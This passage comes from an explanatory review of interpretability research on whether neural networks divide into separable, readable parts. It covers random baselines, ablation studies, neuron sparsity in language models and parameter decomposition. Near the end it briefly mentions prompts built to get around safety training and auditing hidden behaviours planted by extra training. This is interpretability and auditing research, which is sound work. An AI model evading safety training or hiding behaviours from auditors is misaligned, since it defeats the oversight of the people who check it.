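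Computations can also remain separable when features overlap. In the construction for ANDs, each neuron serves many pairs and each pair uses many neurons, but every AND still has a short description and its own readout. Trained models can have readable parts in the same sense. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but one description of the output fits both. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact.

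Conversely, a network could have one neuron per feature and no overlap, and still be impossible to analyse in parts. Suppose it has 20 such neurons, and its answer comes from a random table with an entry for each of the 2²⁰ combinations of their on/off states. No one could describe the effect of one neuron without listing the states of the others.

Researchers disagree about how tangled real neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in an early image model. But even if neurons are clean, the computation they perform together may not divide into parts.

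### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and ran a standard analysis. The results appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn of similar results in AI research. Sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and several other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

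Méloux and colleagues tested this with probes, simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

In another experiment, the probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The token vectors explained about 45% of the variance before any processing, and about 38% after passing through blocks with random weights. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than this baseline, so training added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

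The four tests need baselines for the same reason. Layers, heads and neurons have exactly the same boundaries in a random network as in a trained one. Hänni and colleagues show that suitable random layers make all pairwise ANDs readable, so a successful probe for an AND doesn't show that a model learned to compute it or uses the result. The right baseline depends on the claim. Comparing the network with random-weight copies can show whether training produced a structure, while comparing its neurons with random rotations of the activations can show whether neurons are better parts than arbitrary directions. Twenty random copies are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

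A baseline doesn't help if several explanations of the trained network fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change the output. An analyst looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour could therefore choose A alone or B alone, though the network uses both. Setting either unit to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which reveals that unit's role. In a large network, where backup paths may operate only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which such changes to try.

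## Do trained networks use separate parts for separate tasks?

Most experiments on this question use ablation, switching off or replacing part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. If removing a part harms performance on task A but not task B, the part may be specific to A, or A may just be the harder task, which almost any damage would harm first. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms A but not B and removing another does the reverse. Neuroscientists apply the same standard to brain damage. The answer for trained networks depends heavily on what kind of parts researchers divide them into.

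### Clusters in the wiring

A network's weights alone might reveal its parts, much as a list of which functions call which can show how a program is organised. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated each neuron as a point and the size of the weight between two neurons as the strength of their link. They then sorted the neurons into 12 clusters, using an algorithm that favours keeping strong links within clusters. For each cluster, they calculated the share of its neurons' link strength that went to neurons outside the cluster, then added up the 12 shares. Their main untrained networks scored 10.2 to 10.4, an average share of about 86% per cluster.

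Training usually lowered this score. But any uneven set of weights forms clusters to some extent, so Filan and colleagues also compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Small networks were more clustered than their shuffled copies mainly under certain training methods, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Six larger image classifiers were more clustered than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. Networks that had to add the digits in two unrelated images were also more clustered, relative to shuffled copies, than networks given two images of the same digit.

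These scores don't show what the clusters do. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) removed clusters one layer at a time and compared the damage with the effect of removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Clusters were unusually important more often than chance would predict, but they weren't always more important than the random groups on average. The neurons in a cluster tended to respond to similar image features, but clusters didn't specialise in particular classes. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing the weights to cluster lowers accuracy without giving the clusters task-related roles.

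*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies clustering to GPT-2, a language model with 144 attention heads. Of these, 133 form one connected network, which an algorithm split into five communities of 19 to 38 heads. The split has a modularity score of 0.283, meaning that the share of link strength inside communities is 0.283 higher than random linking would give. If each community has links in proportion to its size, random linking would put about 21% of link strength inside communities, so the actual split is about half inside and half between them. The grouping still isn't arbitrary, because all five induction heads, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen before, landed in the same community in each of ten runs.

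### Masks over individual weights

Two computations can pass through the same neuron but use different weights, so grouping neurons may hide the separation between them. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, worked with individual weights instead. They trained a network, froze its weights, and learned a mask that keeps or removes each one. The mask has to preserve performance on one task while keeping as few weights as possible, so the remaining weights form a subnetwork for that task. Inverting the mask removes this subnetwork and leaves the rest of the network.

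Networks trained on both addition and multiplication used partly different weights for the two, especially in the middle layers. Csordás and colleagues then tested whether a network would use the same part twice. It received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. They tried a feed-forward network and an LSTM, a network that processes its input in steps and could have used one adder twice in a row. Both learned the task almost perfectly. This is how accurate they were after losing the weights for one of the sums:

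| Weights removed | Feed-forward: a + b | Feed-forward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

This is a clear double dissociation, but both parts do addition. The networks learned the same function twice, as if a programmer had pasted its code into two places. An analyst couldn't use one summary for both adders and would have to study each separately, since a finding about one might not hold for the other.

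Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the adder in the same format. This is difficult because ordinary weights move and transform data in the same step.

They found a related problem in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". After training the networks on all kinds of commands, they learned a mask from examples in which "jump" never appeared combined with other words. Those examples still illustrated all the rules, but the resulting subnetwork did much worse on the missing combinations. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for JUMP. The original networks had evidently learned some weights for particular combinations, where a programmer would have written one rule.

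Researchers can also use masks to look for steps within a single task. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images. In one version, three images showed a shape that was inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. They learned one mask to pick out a subnetwork for "inside" and another for "touching", then removed each subnetwork in turn. In most cases, removing a subnetwork hurt performance on its own step more than on the other. They found the same pattern in BERT-Small, a small language model, on tasks about singular and plural agreement.

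Some steps had no clear subnetwork. In image classifiers trained on a rule about whether shapes touch and how many there are, the step for touching had a small subnetwork, but the step for number seemed to be spread out. Three of the results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those for random networks. Pretraining BERT-Small on general text made the separation more reliable, but pretraining did not do so for images. The method can only test a proposed division into steps, because someone must name the steps in advance.

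### Heads and neurons in language models

For larger language models, comparing neurons instead of attention heads can reverse the conclusion. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuits that standard methods find for different tasks. Overlap is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. When the parts were whole components such as attention heads, one method gave overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 in the Gemma-2 models, and two unrelated tasks had identical circuits. Removing another task's circuit often harmed performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. When the parts were neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19, except for one pair of similar tasks.

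Low overlap between the neurons used for two tasks is weak evidence alone, because two small random selections from a large set rarely overlap much. Ablation gives better evidence. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports a 2026 study of six models and 46 tasks that removed the neurons selective for each task and measured the effect on the other 45. Removing language neurons reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models then made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned correctly. When neurons for physical reasoning were removed, the models wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

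This is good evidence of separation between broad domains, but not between tasks within a domain, since disabling the neurons identified with one language task also harmed performance on others. A drop of 20.4% also means that much of the models' language ability survived, either in other neurons or because backups compensated for the disabled ones.

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that a head shared between tasks may respond to different facts in each and affect later components differently. A summary of the head would then have to list its tasks. Sharing would be less of a problem if each head did the same job everywhere, as a shared function does.

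### One component for each class

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, come closest to the way software engineers think about modules. They start from a classifier and make one component per class, each a reduced copy of the network that scores its own class. The combined classifier picks the class with the highest score. A network counts as decomposable if it meets three conditions:

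- The combined classifier disagrees with the original on at most 10% of inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change could alter the answer. In practice, these are the 20% of test inputs with the smallest gap between the top two scores.
- No two components have an overlap above 0.5, measured as for circuits.
- Every component leaves out at least 30% of the network's units.

Without the overlap condition, 14 nearly identical copies of a network could pass. One standard pruning method came close to producing such copies, with a disagreement of only 0.010 and an overlap of 0.994. Testing near the boundaries matters because a poor copy can agree with the original on easy inputs.

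Lee and colleagues froze the weights and learned masks that removed half of the units from each component. They tested BERT-Small on two tasks, sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia-14) and news articles into four topics (AG News):

| Task | Disagreement near boundaries (limit 0.1) | Highest overlap (limit 0.5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | 0.052 | 0.363 | Pass |
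| AG News | 0.213 | 0.395 | Fail |

Components taken from two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, also failed because they disagreed with the original models too often. Removing individual weights instead of whole units could restore agreement, but the components then overlapped almost completely.

Lee and colleagues conclude from this that architecture determines whether a network is decomposable. In their view, language transformers store information about each class in separate places, while vision models spread it out. This is hard to reconcile with their AG News result, where the same architecture failed with more than twice the permitted disagreement. They suggest that each component has more to represent when there are only four classes, but acknowledge that the two tasks differ in other ways. They tested the image classifiers only on CIFAR-10, so the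 effect of architecture can't be separated from that of the task. On the same dataset, Csordás and colleagues found weights in image classifiers that mattered almost exclusively for one class. These findings are compatible, since a class can have some weights of its own and still depend on many shared ones.

Even the pass on DBPedia-14 shows only limited separation. Two random halves of a network share a quarter of its units and together cover three quarters, so their overlap is 0.333, close to the observed maximum of 0.363. With 14 components that each keep half of the units, the average unit belongs to seven components, so an engineer who changed one unit would have to recheck about half of them.

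The components are also unreliable individually. The worst one gave a different answer from the original on 51% of its inputs near the boundary. The combined classifier still passed because it chooses the highest score, which lets other components compensate for such errors. A result for the combined classifier therefore doesn't establish the same result for each component.

### Parts that don't line up with neurons

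Rotating the axes can separate features that share neurons, as in the earlier example with two neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such hidden separations. They used three increasingly flexible methods to divide a network's activations into a part for task A, a part for task B and a remainder. The parts could be sets of neurons, perpendicular subspaces found by a rotation, or subspaces found by a general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space.

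Their clearest example is a recurrent network that sees moving coloured dots and has to report either the direction of motion or the colour. They averaged the results over ten trained networks:

| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Saha and colleagues summarise such results with a double dissociation index. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two side effects, with negative results set to 0. Here, the intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314 and the side effects are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Perfect separation would give about 0.37, because guessing is right half the time, so accuracy could not have fallen much further. Only general linear maps achieved this separation.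 Sets of neurons and rotated subspaces scored close to zero.

They also studied networks trained on 11 tasks at once. One pair of tasks had no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. The index for this pair depended on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each neuron applies:

| Activation function | Neurons | Rotated subspaces | Linear subspaces |
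|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, an analyst who looked only at neurons would have missed the separation. A more thorough search for sets of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. (The slight fall from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from an imperfect search, because every rotation is also a linear map.)

The evidence for larger models is weaker. The paper's abstract says that grammar and meaning in language models, and content and style in vision models, dissociate under ablation, but the experiments on these models didn't ablate anything. Saha and colleagues looked up each sentence's nearest neighbours within a subspace and checked whether they shared its grammar or its meaning. In the language model Pythia 410M, neighbours shared a sentence's grammatical structure much more often in the grammar subspace than in the meaning subspace,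 and the reverse held for meaning. This shows that the model represents the two kinds of information along different directions, but not that it uses those directions to write grammatical sentences.

In their motion and colour networks, single directions explained about 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion signal and 76% for the colour signal, but removing those directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues suggest ablating the vision and language subspaces as a natural next step.

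### From two tasks to a whole network

A flexible enough search can find structure in almost any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, even random networks gave near-perfect matches. Saha and colleagues allowed only linear maps, and checked that these couldn't produce a separation by themselves. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 and maps learned from shuffled answers scored 0.010, so the separation reflects something about the trained networks.

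*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that changing a subspace can affect the output through a route the network doesn't ordinarily use, so the result may not reflect how the network normally works. Suppose neuron A records a feature but no other part of the network uses it, while neuron B drives the output but is always 0. When A is 1, removing the direction halfway between their axes changes the pair from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). The output changes because B is no longer 0, although the network never used the feature. The controls with random maps don't rule this out, because a learned map could find such a direction even if random maps don't.

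A low index is also ambiguous. Saha and colleagues tested two pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, and the index never exceeded 0.052. This could mean that the network's computations are mixed together. But a well-organised program would also score close to zero if both tasks called the same function, since removing that function would break both. The index is therefore higher when a network duplicates a part, as with the adders that Csordás and colleagues found, than when it reuses one.

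The remainder outside the two subspaces also makes it harder to study the parts separately. Removing it lowered performance on the motion and colour tasks by about 15 percentage points each, so a description of the two subspaces leaves out something that both tasks need.

Saha and colleagues report results for three of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven tasks, and leave divisions into more than two task-specific parts for future work. Success on every pair wouldn't guarantee that one division works for all the tasks. If three tasks use three different directions in a plane, a linear map can separate any two of them, so that removing one leaves the other unchanged. But a plane has only two dimensions, so removing either direction also disturbs the third task, whatever map is used. The same can happen on a larger scale in a network with superposition, which could pass every test on pairs of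 features even if no division isolates all the features.

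## How many of a language model's neurons matter for one token?

Researchers who search for hidden subspaces assume that single neurons are poor units to study. In late 2026, researchers at several organisations argued that neurons in current language models are much better units than most of the field had believed. They reported that a model relies on a small share of its neurons for each token, and that most neurons fit a short description. Critics replied that the share varies between models and that the descriptions may hold only for the kinds of text used to test them.

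### Why researchers had turned away from neurons

In 2023, few neurons in language models seemed to have a recognisable function. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer transformer, reported a median neuron interpretability score of 0 out of 14. Cammarata, who recounts this result, had started a project at OpenAI that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Superposition was a possible explanation, because a network with more features than neurons can't have a separate neuron for each feature.

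Bricken and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the model. A sparse autoencoder has a long list of learned directions d₁, d₂ and so on, usually many more than the activations have dimensions. For each activation vector x, it computes a strength for every direction, and nearly all the strengths are 0. The result is

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

where b is a fixed vector and f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths. Analysts then study the directions instead of the neurons.

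The error can make a model's predictions much worse. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, agreed with the general point but said that the right curve is hard to find and that autoencoders might be useful anyway. Still, an analyst who explains only the learned features leaves part of the model's behaviour unexplained.

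Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis found in *Neurons in Large Language Models* that larger models had more neurons that never activated and more that detected particular tokens.

### A circuit of 200 neurons

In November 2025, researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, reported that neurons could do as well as autoencoder features. The work later appeared as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The researchers studied how Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do".

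They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept the neurons with the highest estimates as the circuit, and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then measured how much of the preference remained. Suppose the full model favours the correct verb by 5 points, and by 1 point when every neuron is at its average. A circuit that favours it by 4.6 points preserves (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 90% of the effect. They also fixed only the circuit's neurons at their averages, to check that the preference disappeared.

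About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse than autoencoders partly because they used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output vector, each of which mixes the contributions of all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's contribution eliminated the remaining difference.

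Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

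This is good evidence that some neurons have identifiable roles in a computation, but weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and left 234 others out of the explanation. Changing the group labelled "state" also did not change the model's top answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

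### One main job for most neurons

Cammarata made a broader claim in October 2026. In current language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its fixed vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Cammarata calls these two cases the neuron's poles and counts them separately. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

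The figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, which Cammarata treats as offshoots of its main job. Another neuron first learned to detect "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation and thinks it explains most cases where a neuron seems to mix jobs. Two analysts could agree about everything these neurons do and still count their jobs differently. Cammarata acknowledges this and presents the percentages as a rough guide.

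The essay also attracted attention outside the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works.

A few weeks later, Cammarata's colleagues reported more exact measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to 0. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%.

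They also traced which parts of the model drive each neuron and which parts use its output, then grouped similar cases together. Most neurons had either a single group or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model that had only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
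- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, in passages where it was highly active. Using these predictions in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage caused by switching the neuron off, measured against the most that could be undone.
- **Writing.** The description was enough to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

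The detection test is fairly easy. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, so even a vague description of a Colorado neuron, such as "places in the western United States", might pass. The simulation test is harder, because the predictions have to work inside the model. A vague or plausible description would probably fail it. This matters because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns, many methods produce plausible explanations even for random networks. But the simulation test covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues found weaker ones harder to describe precisely.

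### What a neuron adds

The "John" neuron has the same effect on unrelated inputs, but an automated description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap therefore examined what neurons contribute to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The 1% rate of mixing, where a neuron's contribution carries more than one concept, was measured with the J-lens, a tool that translates a model's internal vectors into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages measurements from many positions in text, and that some are noisy enough to corrupt the average. If the lens sometimes misses a second concept, the true rate could be higher.

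Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. An analyst could then describe an output once instead of translating it again for every layer.

Making a model get a fact wrong, by contrast, usually took changes to many neurons. The model recalled facts through several paths, so removing one neuron that supports a fact won't necessarily remove the fact.

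Linsefors gives another reason to doubt that neurons are heavily overloaded. A method that splits a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If the layers performed more computations than they had neurons, we would expect the method to find more components than neurons, unless it missed many.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

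The 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measures how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, which use every feed-forward block for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The other families showed the same pattern:

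| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters, so the larger models were relatively sparser. But the absolute number rose in every family, and it matters more to someone who has to explain what a model did on one token.

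Part of the rise may come from the way the study set its limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. If a small model has a loss of 3.0 and a large one 2.0, the small model's loss can rise by 0.087 and the large one's by only 0.058. The large model then has to stay closer to its original predictions, which probably takes more neurons. This seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase, but the study's figures don't separate the effect of the limit from that of model size.

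These numbers are also much larger than the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed. Their circuit only had to preserve one choice between two verb forms, and they fixed the other neurons at their averages. The 23-model study had to preserve each model's predictions for the whole vocabulary, and it set the other neurons to 0.

The share for Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. They left another block, the shared expert, untouched because it processes every token. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, the share of active neurons kept was about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered it to 12% for the same rise in loss. By either count, this model is sparser than the largest Gemma 3 model.

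### How much of the selectivity comes from the router

A router can make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends only numbers to one expert, every neuron in that expert will respond only to numbers, even if the neuron would also have responded to names.

The 23-model study checked for this in two mixture-of-experts models. The neurons' strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens among those the router sent them. The study then grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent specialisation came from sorting the tokens.

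The sorting is part of how the model works, so a description of a neuron on the tokens it receives can still be correct. But it shouldn't count as evidence that neurons are naturally specialised, and it may not carry over to a dense model. The study hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the result may differ because the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. Cammarata's figure of 90% isn't directly affected, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model. inneratom-ai plans to test that figure separately.

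### Unusual texts

A description that works on ordinary text may fail on the inputs that matter most for safety. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in new situations. The post asks for tests on unusual text, including gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around its safety training.

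The loss figure has a similar weakness, because it is an average. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If a model's loss is 2.0, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058 per token. If every token's loss rose by that amount, the probability of each correct token would fall by about 6%. But if the whole rise fell on 1% of the tokens, the loss on those would go up by 5.8, and the model would give the correct token about 1/330 of its previous probability. The weak activations could therefore be essential in rare situations and still barely affect the average.

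Evidence from image models is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, were both less complete and harder to understand than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This shows that training a network doesn't guarantee readable neurons. The result is compatible with Cammarata's account of newer models, since Cammarata attributes the messy neurons in early image models largely to design problems that later architectures fixed. With such improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of one early design became easy to interpret.

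### Few neurons can still have many interactions

A neuron passes two of the four tests for a module, boundary and traffic, by design. The 2026 findings suggest that many neurons also do reasonably well on stability, at least when they are strongly active, but none of these findings shows isolation. A program could run only 8% of its functions at a time, each with an accurate comment, and still be hard to analyse in parts if all those functions changed the same global variables.

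The number of active neurons is weak evidence of how many of them depend on one another. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a token, and these form about 41 billion pairs. The sparsity measurements are compatible with every pair mattering, but also with each neuron depending on only ten others, in which case an analyst would have to consider fewer than three million connections. Going from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest would multiply the work by about 400 in the first case and by about 20 in the second.

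OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says ordinary training produces a "dense web of connections". Arora and colleagues measured part of that web in their verb experiment. They started with the 1,000 most important neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections, and removed the weakest connections first. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference for the correct verb.

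100,000 connections is probably more than necessary. In the earlier test, 200 neurons with all their connections were enough, and 200 neurons form at most 19,900 pairs. A better method of choosing connections might need far fewer. But even a few thousand would be a lot to check for a choice between "is" and "are", and the model uses different neurons for other tokens.

Readable neurons can be useful without being modular. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that readable neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models given extra training. An auditor can discover such a behaviour by finding only some of the neurons involved, but ruling one out would also require knowing what all the other neurons can do in combination.

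## Do explanations of a network's parts add up to an explanation of the whole?

Suppose an analyst works out which parts of a network produce its answer on each of two inputs, taken separately. Ideally, both explanations would still hold when combined. For programs, the frame rule gives this kind of assurance about memory that a function doesn't touch. Ordinary training gives a network no such rule. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried to find parts that come close to obeying one. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits a trained model's weights into pieces and requires that any combination of the pieces not needed on an input can be removed without changing the output.

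### Splitting the weights

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each term is a rank-one matrix, which the paper calls a subcomponent. It multiplies u by the dot product of v and an activation vector x, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. The sum can have more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition. Training keeps the remainder small.

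The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used components as large as the whole network, so a thousand components took a thousand times the network's memory. It also needed the number of active components in advance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses rank-one components instead. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each component takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew.

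Both later methods train a second network to estimate how important each subcomponent is on each token, from 0 to 1. This importance is the minimum strength the subcomponent may have, so one with importance 1 must stay fully on, one with importance 0.3 may be at any strength from 0.3 to 1, and one with importance 0 may be anywhere from fully off to fully on. Training rewards low importances, but also requires the model to give nearly the same output at every permitted combination of strengths.

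There are too many combinations of subcomponents to try removing them all, so the 2025 method picked combinations at random. VPD adds a search for the combinations whose removal does the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without this search, training produced decompositions that looked sound under random removal but failed when the removals were chosen to do harm. VPD also penalises subcomponents that are needed often, to encourage splitting any that do two unrelated jobs.

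### Why removing the rest all at once is too weak a test

A simpler test would remove all the unneeded components together and check that the output stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues give a counterexample, a decomposition with a component for each training input. Each of these components produces the right output for its input by itself and is labelled important only for that input. One more component makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition passes the test perfectly, but it is only a lookup table of the training data and could be built without looking inside the network.

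The problem arises even in a network with a single weight that multiplies its input by 2. With two training inputs, the lookup table has three components that sum to 2: one of 2 for the first input, one of 2 for the second, and a third of −2. On the first input, removing the second and third components together leaves the correct weight of 2, but removing only the third leaves 4, which doubles the output. The lookup table therefore fails the stricter test, while the obvious alternative, a single component of 2 needed for both inputs, passes.

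The stricter test also detects pieces whose effects cancel out. Suppose one piece raises a token's score and another lowers it by the same amount. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important under this test.

### When two explanations can be merged

Let S₁ be the set of components needed on input x₁, and S₂ the set needed on x₂. Bushnaq and colleagues want the union of the two sets to work on both inputs:

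- On x₁, the network gives about the same output with S₁ ∪ S₂ as with S₁ alone.
- On x₂, it gives about the same output with S₁ ∪ S₂ as with S₂ alone.

This follows from the stricter test. On x₁, any component that belongs only to S₂ is unneeded, and the test allows unneeded components to stay on. The condition fails in the lookup table because merging the two inputs' explanations gives a weight of 4, which is wrong for both.

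An analyst could then merge explanations of single inputs into an account of a narrow task, such as closing brackets, and then into broader accounts. Merging everything would give back the original network, so the condition matters for the intermediate stages. Unlike the frame rule, the condition holds only approximately, and the evidence for it is a search that found no serious violation, which is weaker than a proof.

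### A four-layer language model in pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed only the 28 million parameters outside the token vectors, as the linkpost *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* explains. These form 24 matrices, which VPD could split into up to 38,912 subcomponents. It used 9,972, of which an average token needed about 205, or 2.1%.

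The table gives the model's loss with different subcomponents left on. The last column translates each loss into training time, as the share of the original model's training compute after which it had reached the same loss:

| What stays on | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
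| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

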